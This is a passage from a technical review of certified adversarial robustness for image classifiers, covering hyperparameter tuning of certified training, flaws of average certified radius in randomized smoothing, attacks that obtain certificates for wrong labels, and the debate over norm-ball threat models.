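Kaulen and colleagues compared methods across the whole trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Earlier researchers usually published one network per method, so comparisons depended on the trade-off each had chosen.

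The study covered plain interval training (IBP), CROWN-IBP (which uses tighter bounds early in training), SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method and benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search three times with 100 trials each. The search used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings. It varied the learning rate, the training radius, the length of the gradual increase in radius, the strength of the attack, and λ or α, among other settings. They also set minimum scores, such as 60% on unaltered images and 40% certified for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, because otherwise the search would have used trials on networks with almost no certificates.

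Running a complete verifier on every trial would have taken too much computation, so the search used certified accuracy from three fast, incomplete verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN on the networks from the resulting front, skipping near-duplicates, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

To compare with earlier work, they picked a point on each new front that was close to or better than a published result. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy. The published figures for SABR and MTL-IBP come from the original papers, and those for IBP from an improved 2021 version.

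| Benchmark | Method | Published | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.95% / 63.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 55.29% / 34.49% |
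| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 39.80% / 30.45% |

The improvements don't seem to come from different software. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in their own library and got similar results.

At the small radii, the mixed losses are clearly better than interval training even when all methods are tuned equally. SABR tends to do best when accuracy on unaltered images matters more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does. The size of the lead depends on tuning, however. On Tiny ImageNet, tuning alone raised SABR's certified accuracy by more than eight points. MTL-IBP, a method from 2023, reached 30.67% at another point on its Pareto front, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT, although Melis and colleagues tuned far less.

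There has been little progress at 8/255. All four methods contribute networks to the combined front, and all certify about 35% of images. Gowal and colleagues had already certified about 32% with plain intervals in 2018. The best figure that Melis and colleagues list for this benchmark is 40.39%, from SortNet, a non-ReLU network with a built-in limit on how much its output can change when its input changes. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

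### How well the cheap score predicts the final one

The search can find the best networks only if the fast verifiers rank them in roughly the same order as the complete verifier. Kaulen and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.76 over the 12 combinations of method and benchmark, ranging from 0.33 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 to 1.00 in several cases.

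The low value makes sense given how MTL-IBP works at small radii. The original MTL-IBP network for 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 51.35% with the fast verifier CROWN and 63.24% with a complete verifier, so the search, which uses CROWN, misses a large part of its score. At 8/255 the two figures are 34.64% and 35.44%. At the small radius, the search probably passes over some networks that only the complete verifier could certify, so the fronts may understate what MTL-IBP can do.

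The average is also a rough estimate. Only networks already on a front went through the complete verifier, between 2 and 13 in each case, so it is little evidence of how well the fast score ranks the rest. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the fast score captures the most important differences, because the fronts mostly beat earlier results.

Complete verification sometimes took longer than the search. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search took 237 hours and verifying the front took 1,311 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced verification to 208 hours and left the front largely unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than gain a few more certificates with longer time limits.

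### Tuning on the test set

Many researchers in this field choose their training settings based on test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main study so that their results would be comparable, but called the practice "clearly problematic". To measure its effect on CIFAR-10, they repeated the search, choosing settings on a validation set of 20% of the training images, which they held out from training, and then ran the complete verifier on the test set.

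At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set strictly dominated those tuned on the validation set for every method, and at 8/255 they almost always did. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks generalize. If the final networks were trained without the validation images, some of the gap may come from the smaller training set rather than the choice of settings.

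Picking the best of many noisy scores inevitably inflates the result somewhat. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy near 64%, the standard error of each score is about half a percentage point. If 300 equally good networks had independent errors of this size, the highest score would on average overstate its network's performance by more than a point. The real effect is smaller because all the networks are tested on the same images, so their errors are correlated.

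Random variation between training runs adds to the problem. The search trained each configuration only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the configurations on the fronts with three random seeds, some were worse than others on both measures. The standard deviation between seeds was as high as 0.5 points, so they treat smaller differences from earlier results as ties. By that standard, many of the reported advances at 8/255 count as ties.

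The certificates are unaffected, but certified accuracy on the test set overestimates certified accuracy on new images. An automated search makes this worse as it runs more trials, because it can find settings that happen to suit the test set.

Automated search over a verifier's own settings is much less risky. If the verifier is sound, trying many settings on a fixed network can bring the number of certified images closer to the true number of robust images, but never above it. Kaulen and Hoos have used this kind of search to configure α,β-CROWN, although Kaulen and colleagues kept the default settings in their comparison to avoid favouring any method.

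## Average certified radius, a score raised by neglecting hard inputs

Randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. It treats the network as a black box, so it works at any size, whereas interval bounds are computed layer by layer, which gets harder as the network grows. Researchers who train networks for smoothing have mostly measured progress by the average certified radius. That average can rise while the classifier gets worse on many inputs, even though every certificate is valid.

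### From noisy votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, which they call the base classifier. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image x, run the base classifier on the result, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives this label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

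R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64.

Suppose an attacker moves the image x by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the label can lose only some of its votes. Cohen and colleagues found that, among all base classifiers that give the label with probability p at x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the cloud towards that boundary by d leaves the label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above one half exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier keeps at least as many votes, so the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p) is valid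 for all of them. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the flat classifier fails just beyond R.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower confidence limit on p. The limit exceeds the true p with a probability of at most 0.1%.
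4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the formula and report the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step uses fresh copies because a label may win the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then overstate its probability. The resulting certificate holds with 99.9% confidence, which is weaker than the certainty of an interval bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) showed that some earlier work, which bounded the runner-up's probability as well as the winner's, divided the permitted risk of error incorrectly among the labels, so its stated confidence was not justified.

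Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 photographs this way at over 1,500 GPU-hours. But at the time of Cohen and colleagues' work, no other certified defence worked on full-resolution ImageNet. They certified 49% of the photographs they tested at a radius of 0.5. For scale, an attacker with a radius of 1.0 could change ten pixels by 80 brightness steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

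The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the confidence limit on p is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered photographs with σ = 0.25 and on 44% with σ = 1.0.

### Turning many radii into one number

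Each smoothed classifier has a curve that gives its certified accuracy at every radius. Two classifiers' curves often cross, which makes it hard to say which classifier is better. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) therefore also reported the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. The ACR equals the area under the classifier's curve.

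MACER also trains on the radius directly. The simplest earlier method, plain noise training, trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the images with the right labels. MACER adds a penalty for each image that the smoothed classifier gets right but whose certified radius falls short of a target. Images that the classifier gets wrong still contribute to the ordinary loss. With the paper's settings, the penalty continues until the radius reaches 4σ, slightly above the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. Vote counts have no slope for gradient descent to follow, so MACER replaces them with the average probability the network assigns to each label.

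On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, MACER reached an ACR of 0.556, compared with 0.538 for a method that trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier. But at a radius of 0.75, the other method had higher certified accuracy, 47% compared with MACER's 43%.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, surveyed 13 papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that proposed general smoothing methods. Ten of them customized the model and claimed the state of the art, seven based on average certified radius alone, without better certified accuracy at every radius.

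### What the average rewards

The constant classifier that Cullen and colleagues described has p = 1 everywhere, so only the number of samples limits its certified radius on inputs it classifies correctly. Sun and colleagues use this to prove that, with enough samples, a constant classifier can exceed any target ACR on any classification problem.

When ten labels are equally common, the theorem matters little in practice. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image and σ = 1.0, the constant classifier's ACR is only about 0.38, because it is right on a tenth of the images and certifies a radius of about 3.8 on each of those. To reach 0.844, the best CIFAR-10 score in the study, it would need roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ copies of each image.

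With two labels the problem appears much sooner. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier, which is right on half of the inputs, with a classifier that has p = 0.9 for the right label on every input. The smoothed version of the second classifier is always right. With σ = 1, their ACRs are:

| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | p = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
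| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, though neither classifier changes. Beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead, because its score keeps growing while the other's cannot exceed 1.28. At the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores about 1.9 and the other about 1.3. Yet at a radius of 1, the constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 50%, compared with 100% for the other.

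This happens because Φ⁻¹ is fairly flat near one half and very steep near 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. That adds as much to the average as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another image, which turns a misclassified image into a correct and certified one. Raising p adds nothing while it stays below one half. After training on CIFAR-10, between 20% and 50% of the images have p below one half, so a method that maximizes ACR gets no immediate benefit from improving them.

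This doesn't prove that anyone's training neglects hard images. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that gains near p = 1 may be difficult to achieve, and most methods don't use ACR as the loss. They therefore compared the networks that the leading methods produce. On CIFAR-10, these networks had more images with p near 0, and more with p near 1, than networks from plain noise training. Sun and colleagues also compared the size of the gradient from easy images (p above one half) with that from hard ones. At σ = 0.5, the gradient from easy images was 0.45 times as large as the gradient from hard ones under plain noise training, and 4.28 times as large under CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR. The ratios for the three other methods they measured were between 0.78 and 1.00, and their order didn't match the order of the methods' ACR, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from p.

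### Building a network to raise the score

The most direct test was to neglect hard images on purpose. Sun and colleagues made three changes to plain noise training:

- **Discarding.** After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes over the data, they removed every training image with p below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0.
- **Reweighting.** They sampled the remaining images in proportion to a rough certified radius, with a minimum weight of 1. The rough radius came from only 16 noisy copies, so the easiest images appeared about 1.6 times as often as the hardest.
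- **Harder noise for easy images.** When the network classified a noisy copy correctly, they used PGD to turn the noise in a worse direction without changing its length, until the network failed or the steps ran out. Copies that already fooled the network stayed as they were, so the extra training went to easy images.

With all three changes, their network had a higher ACR on CIFAR-10 than any earlier method they compared it with. The table shows the results at σ = 1.0.

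| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Three changes | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The modified training raised average certified radius by more than half compared with plain noise training, but lowered certified accuracy at radius zero by 9.5 points. The two methods' certified accuracy curves cross at a radius of about 0.5.

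The record is convincing only at σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.25 the new network scored 0.564 against 0.562 for CAT-RS, but the average over three training runs was 0.561, so the lead is probably noise. On ImageNet, two of the three changes achieved between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's improvement over plain noise training, but did not beat that method. The results on both datasets support the weaker claim that a few crude changes reproduce most of five years' progress on this score.

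Most of the accuracy loss came from concentrating training on images that were already easy, not from discarding hard ones. At σ = 1.0, reweighting and harder noise together gave 39.7% accuracy at radius zero. Adding the discarding step raised it to 42.0%, and accuracy rose at every other radius too. Perhaps the network could not have learned those images at that noise level, and dropping them left more training steps for the others.

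### Valid certificates, misleading average

Each reported radius was still, at 99.9% confidence, no larger than the true distance to the nearest image that changes the smoothed classifier's answer. ACR, the mean of these radii, is therefore a lower limit on the mean true distance, apart from rare statistical failures. But few people want a large mean distance for its own sake. If one image's certified radius grows from 2.0 to 3.8 while two others fall from 0.9 to zero, the mean doesn't change. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns some difficult faces.

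The choice of average had already changed the apparent effect of noise in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021), which trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at noise levels (σ) from 0.12 to 3.0. The mean radius over all test images, counting errors as zero, peaked at 0.51 when σ was 0.5 and then fell to 0.32. The mean over correctly classified images rose throughout, from 0.34 to 1.80, because it excluded the images that the classifier got wrong. Hard images also tended to belong to particular classes. At σ = 1.0, the smoothed classifier was right on 68% of ships and 22% of cats.

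The harm from neglecting hard inputs depends on how freely one can choose σ. The fall from 51.5% to 42.0% happened at σ = 1.0, which nobody would choose for high accuracy on unaltered images, since plain noise training reached 81.3% at σ = 0.25. If one picks the best of the three noise levels separately for each radius, the network with the three changes is behind plain noise training only at radius zero, by 76.6% to 81.3%. It leads by 69.1% to 66.7% at a radius of 0.25, by 59.3% to 50.0% at 0.5, and by 38.9% to 23.8% at 1.0. By that comparison, concentrating on easy images is a reasonable way to get robustness at any positive radius in the table. It remains a poor choice for someone who must use a single, fairly high σ and also needs accuracy at small radii.

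Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their own changes and the earlier methods increase certified accuracy at large radii, and that the field has made real progress. They object to calling a training method state of the art based on average certified radius alone, when its gains at large radii come with losses elsewhere.

### Reporting the whole distribution

One of two recommended replacements for average certified radius is to report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each one. This applies when everyone uses the same number of samples and the same confidence. It matches the practice for interval-trained networks, where the radius is fixed in advance.

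When the number of noisy copies per image varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, measured with about 100,000 copies. One network beats another only if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, at least as many test images have p above the threshold. The constant classifier can't beat a good network this way, because too few of its images have p above the thresholds near 0.5. Readers can also use the distribution to predict results for fewer copies without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1.0, 100 copies and 99% confidence requires p of about 0.81. In their network, 31.6% of the test images reach that value, so that is the expected certified accuracy.

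Many comparisons of these distributions have no winner. Plain noise training had the largest share of images for thresholds between 0.5 and about 0.65 at all three noise levels, so none of the newer methods beat it at every threshold. At σ = 0.5, the network with the highest ACR was the worst for thresholds below 0.75. The distributions also depend on σ, so we can't use them to directly compare classifiers that use different amounts of noise.

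Choosing σ separately for each image can also avoid sacrificing small radii for large ones. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate remains valid if σ varies between images, provided that it is constant throughout the certified ball. They use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that the choice is the same for all nearby images, and another to choose the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the permitted failure probabilities of the two certificates add up. They reported their results radius by radius. On CIFAR-10, the relative improvements over earlier methods with variable noise were 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

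*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still treats ACR as an important quantity, alongside certified accuracy. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which covers models that estimate quantities such as a person's age, reports the mean certified radius together with the model's average error. The settings with the largest mean radius used the most noise tested, but more noise also made the age estimates less accurate.

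## Where the norm ball is the wrong test

Every score so far measures whether a classifier's answer stays the same throughout a norm ball, but people want a classifier that gives the label a person would give. A norm ball leaves out many altered images that look unchanged to people, so an attacker can use one of them to fool a certified classifier. A large enough ball also contains images that show something else, and a classifier certified over that ball can mislabel them because its answer stays the same.

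### Strong certificates for wrong labels

Norms measure changes in pixel values, which are a poor guide to how different two images look. A full-size ImageNet photograph usually enters a network as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 values. Brightening every value by one step out of 255 changes the photograph by about 1.5 in ℓ2 distance. That is three times the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their test photographs. The classifier's answer probably wouldn't change, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that.

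Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, searched for large changes that look natural and mislead the classifier. They dropped the fixed limit on size and instead penalized roughness and colour shifts. The resulting changes were mostly smooth lightening and darkening, which can be large in any norm.

They also looked for images that would get a wrong label with a strong certificate, while most attackers look only for a wrong label. Against randomized smoothing, they tried to alter the image so that the network would give its noisy copies the same wrong label, because the certified radius grows with that agreement. Against interval-trained networks, they used the training loss but adjusted the image instead of the weights. The loss that engineers minimize to certify right labels can therefore also be used to find images whose wrong labels are certified.

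The table shows the mean certified radius for smoothed classifiers, first on the original images and then on the altered, mislabelled ones.

| Data | Noise level σ | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
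| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certified radii than the right ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, the wrong labels' radii were about equal to the right labels' at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller at the other two. The ImageNet search tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for each photograph, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Training the smoothed classifier against attacks didn't remove the problem on CIFAR-10, where the mean radius at σ = 0.5 was 0.60 on original images and 0.65 on altered ones.

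The interval-trained networks came from CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds early in training. At a radius of 2/255, the nine small networks gave certified wrong labels to 46% of the altered images on average, and the eight large ones to 50%. (The paper's text gives roughly 15%, which doesn't match its table.) The same networks gave certified right labels to 42% and 46% of the original images. At 8/255, about 33% of the altered images got certified wrong labels, and 28% or 29% of the original images got certified right labels.

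Ghiasi and colleagues published examples of the altered images but no viewer ratings, so their claim that the images look natural rests on their own judgement.

### Why no theorem was broken

Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly with certified radius R, and labels an altered version of it incorrectly with certified radius R′. Every image within R of the original gets the right label, and every image within R′ of the altered version gets the wrong one. No image can get both labels, so the two balls can't overlap, and an attacker must move the original image by at least R + R′ to get a wrong label certified at radius R′.

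For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the mean radii in the table add up to 1.12. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads a distance of 1.12 evenly changes each value by about five brightness steps out of 255. The certificates correctly rule out attacks at any smaller distance, but a change of five steps can be hard to see.

It is a mistake to treat a certificate as evidence that the label is right. Cullen and colleagues point out that researchers usually describe the certified radius as a distance within which no adversarial example exists, but it only guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within that distance. These guarantees are equivalent only when the predicted label is known to be right. In practice, a certificate may describe the distance from a clean image to the nearest adversarial one, from an adversarial image back to the original, or from one adversarial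 image to another with a different wrong label.

They conclude that the existence of a certificate doesn't show whether anyone has attacked the image. They say that treating a small radius as a warning is a heuristic without theoretical support. Adversarial examples do tend to lie close to a boundary between classes, but the CIFAR-10 results above show that an attacker who aims for a large radius can reverse the pattern. In their view, the user of a deployed classifier can reliably learn only one thing from a certificate scheme, which is that some images have no certificate.

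An attacker can also benefit from a mismatch between norms because a certificate in one norm can shrink sharply when converted to another, as Cullen and colleagues show. For the ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of only a third of a brightness step per value if every value changes, which is almost no guarantee for a user concerned with small changes to every pixel.

Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may therefore become "security theater", with users neglecting other protections because the word "guarantee" reassures them. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect the false sense of security to outweigh the gain. Their paper contains no data on this prediction about how people behave. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that publishing certificates may also help attackers directly, because the radii show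 them where it is pointless to search.

### Digits that turn into other digits

The reverse problem occurs inside the ball, where a change can alter what people see but leave the classifier's answer the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied such changes, which they called invariance-based adversarial examples, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used MNIST digits because this was the only image task at the time on which anyone had trained networks to resist changes in a large ball.

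The researchers altered the digits in two ways. For each of 100 random test digits, a program searched for an image of a different digit that closely matched it after small rotations, shifts and changes of size, then moved every pixel towards that image as far as the limit allowed. One of them also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

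| Largest change to any pixel | Altered by | Digits that became another digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a limit of 0.4 allows an attacker to fade the original strokes to 0.6 and draw new ones at 0.4. At a limit of 0.5, every ball contains the same uniformly grey image, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. No classifier can therefore have certificates at that radius for two different labels.

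Tramèr and colleagues tested a CROWN-IBP network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but agreed with people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was correct and the network's answers stayed constant as guaranteed, but they were wrong because the alterations had changed the right answer.

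A classifier that always agreed with people would have low certified accuracy at radius 0.4, because it would change its answer wherever people change theirs. On the digits altered by hand, it could reach at most 12%, while the certified network has 87%. Fifty digits give only a rough estimate, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Beyond some point, a classifier can raise its certified accuracy at this radius only by disagreeing with people more often.

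The same problem appears at 0.3, a standard radius for digits. People saw a different digit in 21% to 26% of cases there, so a classifier that matched people could certify at most about 79% of the digits. Yet the interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues certified about 92%. This is the clearest case of a sound bound continuing to improve after the property people wanted had started to get worse.

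### How training finds the wrong feature

Tramèr and colleagues use an invented task to explain how a classifier can do so well for the wrong reason. In a simplified version, each input has two numbers. The first is ½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign nearly always matches the label in the curated data that researchers collect, but is almost unrelated to it in the wider world.

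A classifier that uses the first number can be stable only for changes smaller than ½, because a larger change can flip the sign, while one that uses the second number is stable for changes up to almost 1. At a training radius of 0.6, the first classifier has a certified accuracy of zero, even though its rule is correct, and the second has nearly 100%. Test data from the same collection won't expose the second classifier's mistake, but an attacker can expose it by changing the first number from ½ to −0.1, which changes the true label but not the classifier's answer.

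Digits offer similar shortcuts. The number of bright pixels should have little to do with whether an image shows an 8, yet in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel. MNIST digits are also centred and cleaned up, so the dataset may have nothing like the in-between images that people drew by hand.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against PGD attacks at radii from 0 to 0.4. As the training radius rose, the networks agreed with people less often on the digits that had changed, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 agreed less often than an ordinary network. Among the digits that people saw differently after changes of at most 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new label in only 33% of cases, and a network trained against attacks of that size never did.

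Rotating and shifting the training digits made the networks agree with people more often, because it discouraged them from using features that depend on the digits being neatly aligned. The networks trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

### Why a better radius is only a partial fix

A smaller radius avoids these errors, but gives up protection against larger changes that people ignore. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Pasting a pineapple over the bird moves the photograph an ℓ2 distance of 19, but random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Any ball around the photograph that contains all such noise also contains the pineapple image, so a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball is wrong about the pineapple. If the classifier's answer is constant only in a smaller ball, the noise may change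 it. The certified radii that randomized smoothing currently achieves on ImageNet are far below 19, so this particular conflict does not yet arise.

They also prove that a better measure of distance would be hard to find. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could build a perfect classifier by storing one example of each class and giving a new image the label of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore at least as hard as solving the original task.

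The radius at which the problem arises depends on the data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the usual radius. The team trained a network on attacked images, without certificates, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

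The three people did 25% worse on these images than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have been right on every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy under attack would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. The network and most of the people chose the same wrong class for 39% of the invalid images, and the rest were too ambiguous to recognize. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted trends across many training runs and predicted that network accuracy under attack would level off near 90% however much computation went into training.

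The study had only three participants, all members of the research team. The images came from attacks on one unusually robust network, and attacks on ordinary networks mostly produce changes that don't mislead people who have time to look. But the attacks were designed to fool the network, and a search for images that fool people might find more of them.

If the estimate is roughly right, about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images have a version within 8/255 that people can't match to the original label. Certified accuracy at this radius is only 35% to 40%, so certified training can improve a lot before the score conflicts with human judgement. Networks trained against attacks are much closer to that point.

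Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid images from the test, which raised their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The fix suits attack-based tests because they produce a list of altered images that people can inspect. A certificate covers every image in the ball, so someone would first have to search the ball for images that look different to people.

Later definitions address this problem, but the usual test hasn't changed much. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, so turning a 3 into a 5 is not an attack on the 3, and a network that still answers "3" has mislabelled a 5. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still uses the ball of radius 8/255, which it describes as the most common choice for CIFAR images.

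### The case for norm balls

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend both the norm ball and the effort to certify it. They acknowledge that norm balls are too weak as a threat model, since real attackers don't limit themselves to small changes, and also too strong, since few attackers control every pixel. Their main claim, similar to that of Carlini and colleagues, is that stability under small changes is a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. If a change that people can't see alters the answer, the model is relying on something irrelevant to the task.

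Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can define "looks the same" in general precisely enough to certify it. One could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks, and the certificate would depend on an unreliable judge. They see this as a reason to start with what researchers can state exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar case for norms, which match human perception imperfectly but define a threat model explicitly. Tramèr and colleagues reach much the same view of the difficulty with their proof about distances, but they take it as a reason to doubt that robustness in norm balls can lead to general robustness.

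Their other main argument is that certification ends the cycle of publishing, breaking and patching defences. They state this as a theorem. If the true label is constant throughout the ball around every natural input, and the attacker stays inside the ball, then the classifier's accuracy under any attack, including attacks not yet invented, is at least its certified accuracy on natural inputs.

A companion theorem covers a classifier that abstains when it can't certify its answer. If the classifier does answer, and the attacker moved the image by no more than the certified radius, it gives the same answer it would have given on the original.

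### What the defence answers

The minimum-requirement argument is only partly successful against changes outside the ball. It shows that the attacks of Ghiasi and colleagues don't make small-norm certificates worthless, because a classifier without them would be open to small changes as well as large ones. But a classifier that meets a minimum requirement may still be insecure. The theorem about abstaining assumes that the attacker stays within the certified radius, and Ghiasi and colleagues' Shadow Attack gets its certificates by going outside it. Certification therefore ends the cycle of attack and patch only for changes inside the ball.

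Mangal and colleagues begin their case for robustness research with attacks that certificates at the usual radii wouldn't cover, such as patches on road signs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that norm-bounded changes also can't represent ordinary variation between images. In reply, Mangal and colleagues note that methods for norm balls can carry over to other changes, such as rotations, by bounding the angle instead of the pixels. They also cite findings that robustness in norm balls can improve robustness to other changes, but this empirical tendency doesn't guarantee robustness for a particular image.

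The objection that certificates can cover wrong labels matters mainly for a classifier in use. The guarantee Mangal and colleagues offer there is only that a small change to the input didn't alter the answer, which may have been wrong from the start. But they cite studies of vision-based control systems in which classifiers were more accurate on inputs where their answers were stable, so on ordinary inputs a certificate is probably some evidence that the label is right. It is much weaker evidence when an attacker may have chosen the image to get a certificate.

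If a classifier refuses to answer without a certificate, an attacker who can't change its answer may still be able to make it refuse by removing the certificate. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the classifier less useful.

The defence works against the invariance failures only at small radii. Mangal and colleagues agree that nobody should expect a constant answer when a change is visible and alters the meaning. Their theorem assumes that the true label is constant in the ball, which they consider a mild assumption because natural images with different labels tend to be far apart in standard datasets. If two such images are at least two radii apart, their balls at most touch, and some classifier can give a constant answer in each.

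That doesn't show that people's labels are constant in each ball. In the experiment on digits, the 5 made from a 3 was not in the dataset, so measuring the distances between natural digits could not have revealed it. Relying on the theorem requires checking what people see inside the ball at the chosen radius. An automatic search can badly understate the problem. At radius 0.4, the program of Tramèr and colleagues changed the label of 37% of the digits, while one person with an image editor changed 88%.

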